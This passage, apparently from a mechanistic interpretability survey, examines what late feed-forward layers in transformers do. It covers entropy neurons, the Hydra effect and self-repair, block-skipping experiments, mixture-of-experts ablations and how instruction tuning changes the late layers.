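Feed-forward layers can thus infer a rule and apply it, an ability many researchers associate with attention. Here, though, their input already contained every position, which resembles what a late feed-forward layer receives at the last token after attention has gathered information from earlier tokens.

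The resemblance is limited. This network had separate weights for each position and processed sequences of only five symbols, whereas a transformer's feed-forward layer receives a single vector in which attention has combined information from hundreds of tokens. Li and Webb also do not establish how the network carries out the rule. In their experiments, the variety of the training data mattered more than the architecture. When each symbol always had the same role in training, the intervention almost never switched the answer, whether or not the network had attention.

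## What else do late feed-forward layers do?

A late feed-forward layer can change the probability of an answer without adding any information about the question. Some neurons make the model more or less confident overall, and others lower the score of the top-scoring word. Both affect recovery rates and ablation scores, so a large effect in a late block doesn't necessarily mean that the block helped work out the answer.

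### Adjusting confidence

The final normalisation divides the vector by the typical size of its numbers, so a neuron that makes the vector longer shrinks all the word scores, even if its value points in a direction that the word-prediction matrix ignores.

Suppose the final vector has four numbers. The matrix reads the first three as scores for "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" and ignores the fourth, to which a neuron adds 8:

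| | Vector | Divisor | "Yes" | "No" | "Maybe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the neuron | (4, 2, 0, 0) | 2.24 | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| With the neuron | (4, 2, 0, 8) | 4.58 | 48% | 31% | 20% |

The ranking stays the same, but the probabilities move closer together. The logit difference between "Yes" and "No" also halves, from 0.89 to 0.44, so measuring logit differences instead of probabilities doesn't remove the effect.

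Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found such neurons in the last feed-forward layer of models ranging from GPT-2 Small to LLaMA2 7B. They call these entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. In GPT-2 Small, the word-prediction matrix nearly ignores about 12 of the 768 directions in the residual stream, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions.

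To test the mechanism, researchers set each neuron's activation to its average, with LayerNorm's divisor first free to change and then held fixed. For 100 random neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) supports this explanation. Ablating three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by over 3% but changed the average prediction error by only 0.1%. In a version of the model without normalisation, ablating them changed neither entropy nor prediction error.

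These neurons seem to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. When GPT-2 Small processes a passage of random text for the second time, it predicts each next word with very high confidence. Holding one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first pass through the text reduced entropy on the second by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation close to its earlier level. Attention therefore supplies information that a feed-forward layer acts on, much as the common account describes, but here the layer lowers the model's confidence instead of producing an answer.

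Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that shift the model's predictions towards or away from the overall word frequencies in the training text. These neurons, too, can make a model less confident without adding any information about the prompt.

Entropy neurons could make the results of a patching experiment misleading. Suppose noise on a photograph makes these neurons more active, so the right answer becomes less likely but remains the most likely one. Restoring the last feed-forward output would then recover some of the lost probability, whether the right answer was "Yes" or "No". Holding the final divisor fixed would reveal this effect, but adding questions about absent objects would not. The experiments covered only the last layer, though, so entropy neurons are a poor explanation for effects spread across many late blocks.

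### Pushing down the leading word

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model with 32 blocks. They first decoded the layer's output at the last token, with the divisor held fixed, to see how much it directly added to the leading word's score. Then they replaced that output with the layer's output for other prompts and recorded how far the word's final score fell.

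For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the leading word's score by less than the layer had directly added to it, even though later layers also lost part of their input. When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the leading word's score, lowered it less once the attention layer no longer raised it.

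Made-up scores for "baseball" show how the two responses add up:

| Source | Intact model | First attention layer removed |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | +10 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +1 | +4 |
| Late feed-forward layers | −6 | −2 |
| Total | 5 | 2 |

The first attention layer contributed 10 points, but its ablation score is only 3 because later layers restored the other 7. That is close to the roughly 70% that McGrath and colleagues measured for layers in the middle of the model. Removing the late feed-forward layers from the intact model would raise "baseball" by 6 points, so they would appear to work against the right answer, even if they usefully prevent overconfidence.

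The balance between the two responses shifted with depth. When the researchers removed attention in layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from feed-forward layers. The size of layer 23's direct contribution accounted for 92% of the variation in the amount of compensation. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn such compensation from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but this model was trained without it.

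Late suppression doesn't appear everywhere. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a search for it in the feed-forward layers of blocks 28–35, using 160 pairs of prompts. Patching each layer's output at the last token revealed no layer responsible for the suspected suppression, and the layers in blocks 28 and 31 favoured the right answer.

### Does the model repair itself?

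Researchers often call this compensation self-repair, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the later components do the same thing in an undamaged model. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict.

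The researchers varied the signal from these core neurons gradually. They set its strength λ to 1 for the ordinary run, 0 for a value halfway between a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 for the counterpart's value. Within this range, the contribution of a later component was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose "own" is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. The component contributes 1 point against the verdict in the ordinary run, 0.5 points for it when the core signal is neutral, and 2 points for it when the signal is reversed. The same rule produces all three results, but someone who saw only the first two might conclude that the component had changed its behavior to compensate for the damage.

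Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at three strengths, then used them to predict the results at two others, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. Of 81 later components, 52 reliably opposed the core signal and 16 reliably reinforced it. That ratio may not hold for models in general, because the researchers chose components whose values strongly promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The lines also stopped fitting well when the researchers pushed the signal beyond its natural range.

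The same formula can explain why some backups look inactive. If "own" is 1.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes nothing in the ordinary run, but adds 1.5 when the core signal is neutral. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding such backups by first removing the main components, then looking for others whose removal has become more damaging.

Layers also partly counteract one another when no component has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent blocks' contributions to the residual stream pointed in partly opposite directions in five of seven model families, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Feed-forward outputs tended to oppose both the attention output just before them and the previous block's feed-forward output. When the researchers doubled one block's contribution, the next block opposed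 it more strongly.

The correction cancelled some directions almost completely, while others grew by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one block adds several possible features and the next removes the wrong ones, though they didn't test this. Either way, finding content in one layer's output doesn't show that later layers keep it. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the models, so earlier layers also remove content.

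### What happens when blocks are skipped or swapped

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, removed single blocks from GPT-2 and Pythia models and also swapped neighbouring ones. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, which suggests that not every block needs the finished work of the one before it. Swapping two middle blocks did less damage than removing one. However, removing the first block was disastrous, as Belrose and colleagues had also found, and moving the last block badly damaged the Pythia models.

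Lad and colleagues propose four overlapping stages: joining word pieces, building features, turning features into predictions, and sharpening the predictions. They base the last two partly on classifying neurons by their weights. Neurons that strongly promote a small set of words became common after the midpoint and peaked about 85% of the way through the layers. Neurons that strongly suppress a small set outnumbered them in the last few blocks. In some Pythia models, the decoded predictions became less confident at the end, so "sharpening" does not always fit. The researchers did not remove the classified neurons to see what each one did.

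Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether later blocks build on earlier ones. They skipped one block of Llama 3.1 70B at a time while it processed school mathematics problems, and measured how much the output of every later block changed. Skipping a block in the first half often changed later outputs substantially, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the current prediction about as much. When they skipped second-half blocks only at earlier tokens, the computations at later tokens barely changed, except for a few blocks at the very top.

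The researchers conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the probabilities of the next word. Two other results support this. Layer outputs in the second half tended to point in the same direction as the residual stream, which strengthens what it already contains. When the researchers trained linear maps to predict the vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, blocks at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread similar processing over more blocks.

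But late blocks can be independent of one another and still create new content. Several late feed-forward layers could each match the question with the picture and raise the score of "Yes" without needing the others' outputs, so skipping one would hardly change what the rest do. The skipping experiment is good evidence against a long chain in which each late layer works on the previous one's result, but it doesn't show whether the layers combine information in parallel or amplify what is already there.

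Csordás and colleagues also found no sign that models used later blocks for harder mathematics questions or for questions with more reasoning steps. They tested only 20 examples at each level, and the result doesn't rule out composition within the first half of the blocks. Small transformers they trained from scratch on mathematics did use later blocks for later steps, so the limited use of depth isn't built into the architecture. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same under-use of depth in Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and in versions trained for reasoning. It relies on cosine similarities and the logit lens, which give weaker evidence than skipping blocks.

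### Early guesses and late choices

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, describe the process as guessing and then refining. They applied the tuned lens to four models predicting the next token of Wikipedia text. In Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time after the first block and about a third of the time after the last. About 80% of those early guesses later changed.

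The guesses may come partly from the lens. A lens trained to match the model's final predictions does best by predicting common words when it can't extract anything more specific. Gupta and colleagues trained another lens that learned from the most frequent token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early layers. This rules out one kind of training bias, but it doesn't show that the guesses come from the model itself.

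Their experiment on multiple-choice questions doesn't rely on the lens. They took the vector at the answer position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative, and copied it into a question with the options A, B, C and D. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the vector in an early block, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it after a transition around the middle. By then, the vector evidently determined which set of answers the model chose from.

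According to the tuned lens, the model selects one of these options only in the later blocks. The copying test can't confirm this timing, because a vector that already contained the choice would also have produced "positive" or "negative". Copying a vector between two questions with the same options but different answers would show when the choice becomes fixed. A high rank for "Yes" in the middle of the network may likewise mean only that "Yes" is a permitted answer.

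### Late layers in mixture-of-experts models

Models that split their feed-forward layers into experts give mixed evidence about the importance of late layers. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports tests on OLMoE, a 16-block model. Removing the three highest-weighted experts from the last block raised the prediction error by 0.214, compared with at most 0.061 for the other blocks tested. Most of the increase came from a minority of tokens. With seven experts removed, the median increase stayed below 0.02 in every block, but at the 95th percentile the increase was 2.633 in the last block and at most 0.709 in the others.

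The last block may stand out partly because no later layer can compensate for the loss of its experts, so these experts do not necessarily contribute more than those in earlier blocks.

*Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (2026) seems to find the opposite in a model with 40 layers. With 40% expert masking in the last ten layers, 80 of 100 responses remained good or similar to the original, compared with 64 for the first ten layers and 67 for the middle twenty. This automatic score is rough, and a response can remain acceptable even when the probabilities of many words have changed. Both results could be right if late experts mostly make small adjustments that matter a lot for a few tokens.

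*MoE Lens* (2026) shows that the decoded predictions of mixture-of-experts models move gradually towards the final prediction as experts add their outputs. This pattern is consistent with refinement, but it would also appear if the experts kept adding new content.

### New content, confidence or form?

A rising score for the right answer has at least three possible explanations, and each calls for a different test:

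| Explanation | What the late layer does | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Widens or narrows the lead of an existing answer | Hold the final divisor fixed and check whether the ranking changes |
| Output form | Turns an answer the model already has into the required word | Keep the problem the same but change the permitted words |
| New content | Works out something its input didn't contain | Copy the inputs and the answer separately, just before and just after the layer |

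These explanations can overlap. A layer that amplifies "Yes" relative to "No" passes the fixed-divisor test but may still add nothing new, so the copying test matters most for deciding whether a layer composed its answer. Addition in block 18 of Llama-3.1-8B passes the copying test. The later change from "wood" to "Wood" in LLaVA clearly converts the answer to its output form.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, is another way to study form. In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) measured how far the prediction decoded at each layer was from the model's final prediction, in six models before and after tuning. The tuned models settled on their final predictions in later layers. The difference remained when Zhou compared only tokens with similar final confidence, so confidence alone doesn't explain it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025)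 found that entropy neurons are nearly the same before and after this kind of training.

Zhou then exchanged feed-forward layers between the two versions of five models. The table shows how this changed the average distance from the final prediction over the last fifth of the blocks:

| Layers exchanged | Tuned layers put into the original | Original layers put into the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
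| Early | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Middle | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| Late | +0.34 | −0.51 |

Random changes of matched size in late layers had almost no effect. But the "late" group covered about 40% of each model, and results were less consistent when Zhou narrowed it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the last few layers.

In Gemma 3 4B, replacing the tuned model's late feed-forward layers with those from before tuning made its responses less like an assistant's. The unaltered tuned model won blind comparisons on 94.7% of the prompts that tested this. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%, and accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 85.0% to 92.5%. Tuning therefore seems to have changed the late layers' effect on the form of an answer more than on its content.

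Late feed-forward layers may still handle more than form, because the exchange replaced them with working layers from the original model, which may retrieve facts or combine information in much the same way. Removing the layers altogether, or copying the inputs and answer around each one, would test for computations that both versions share.
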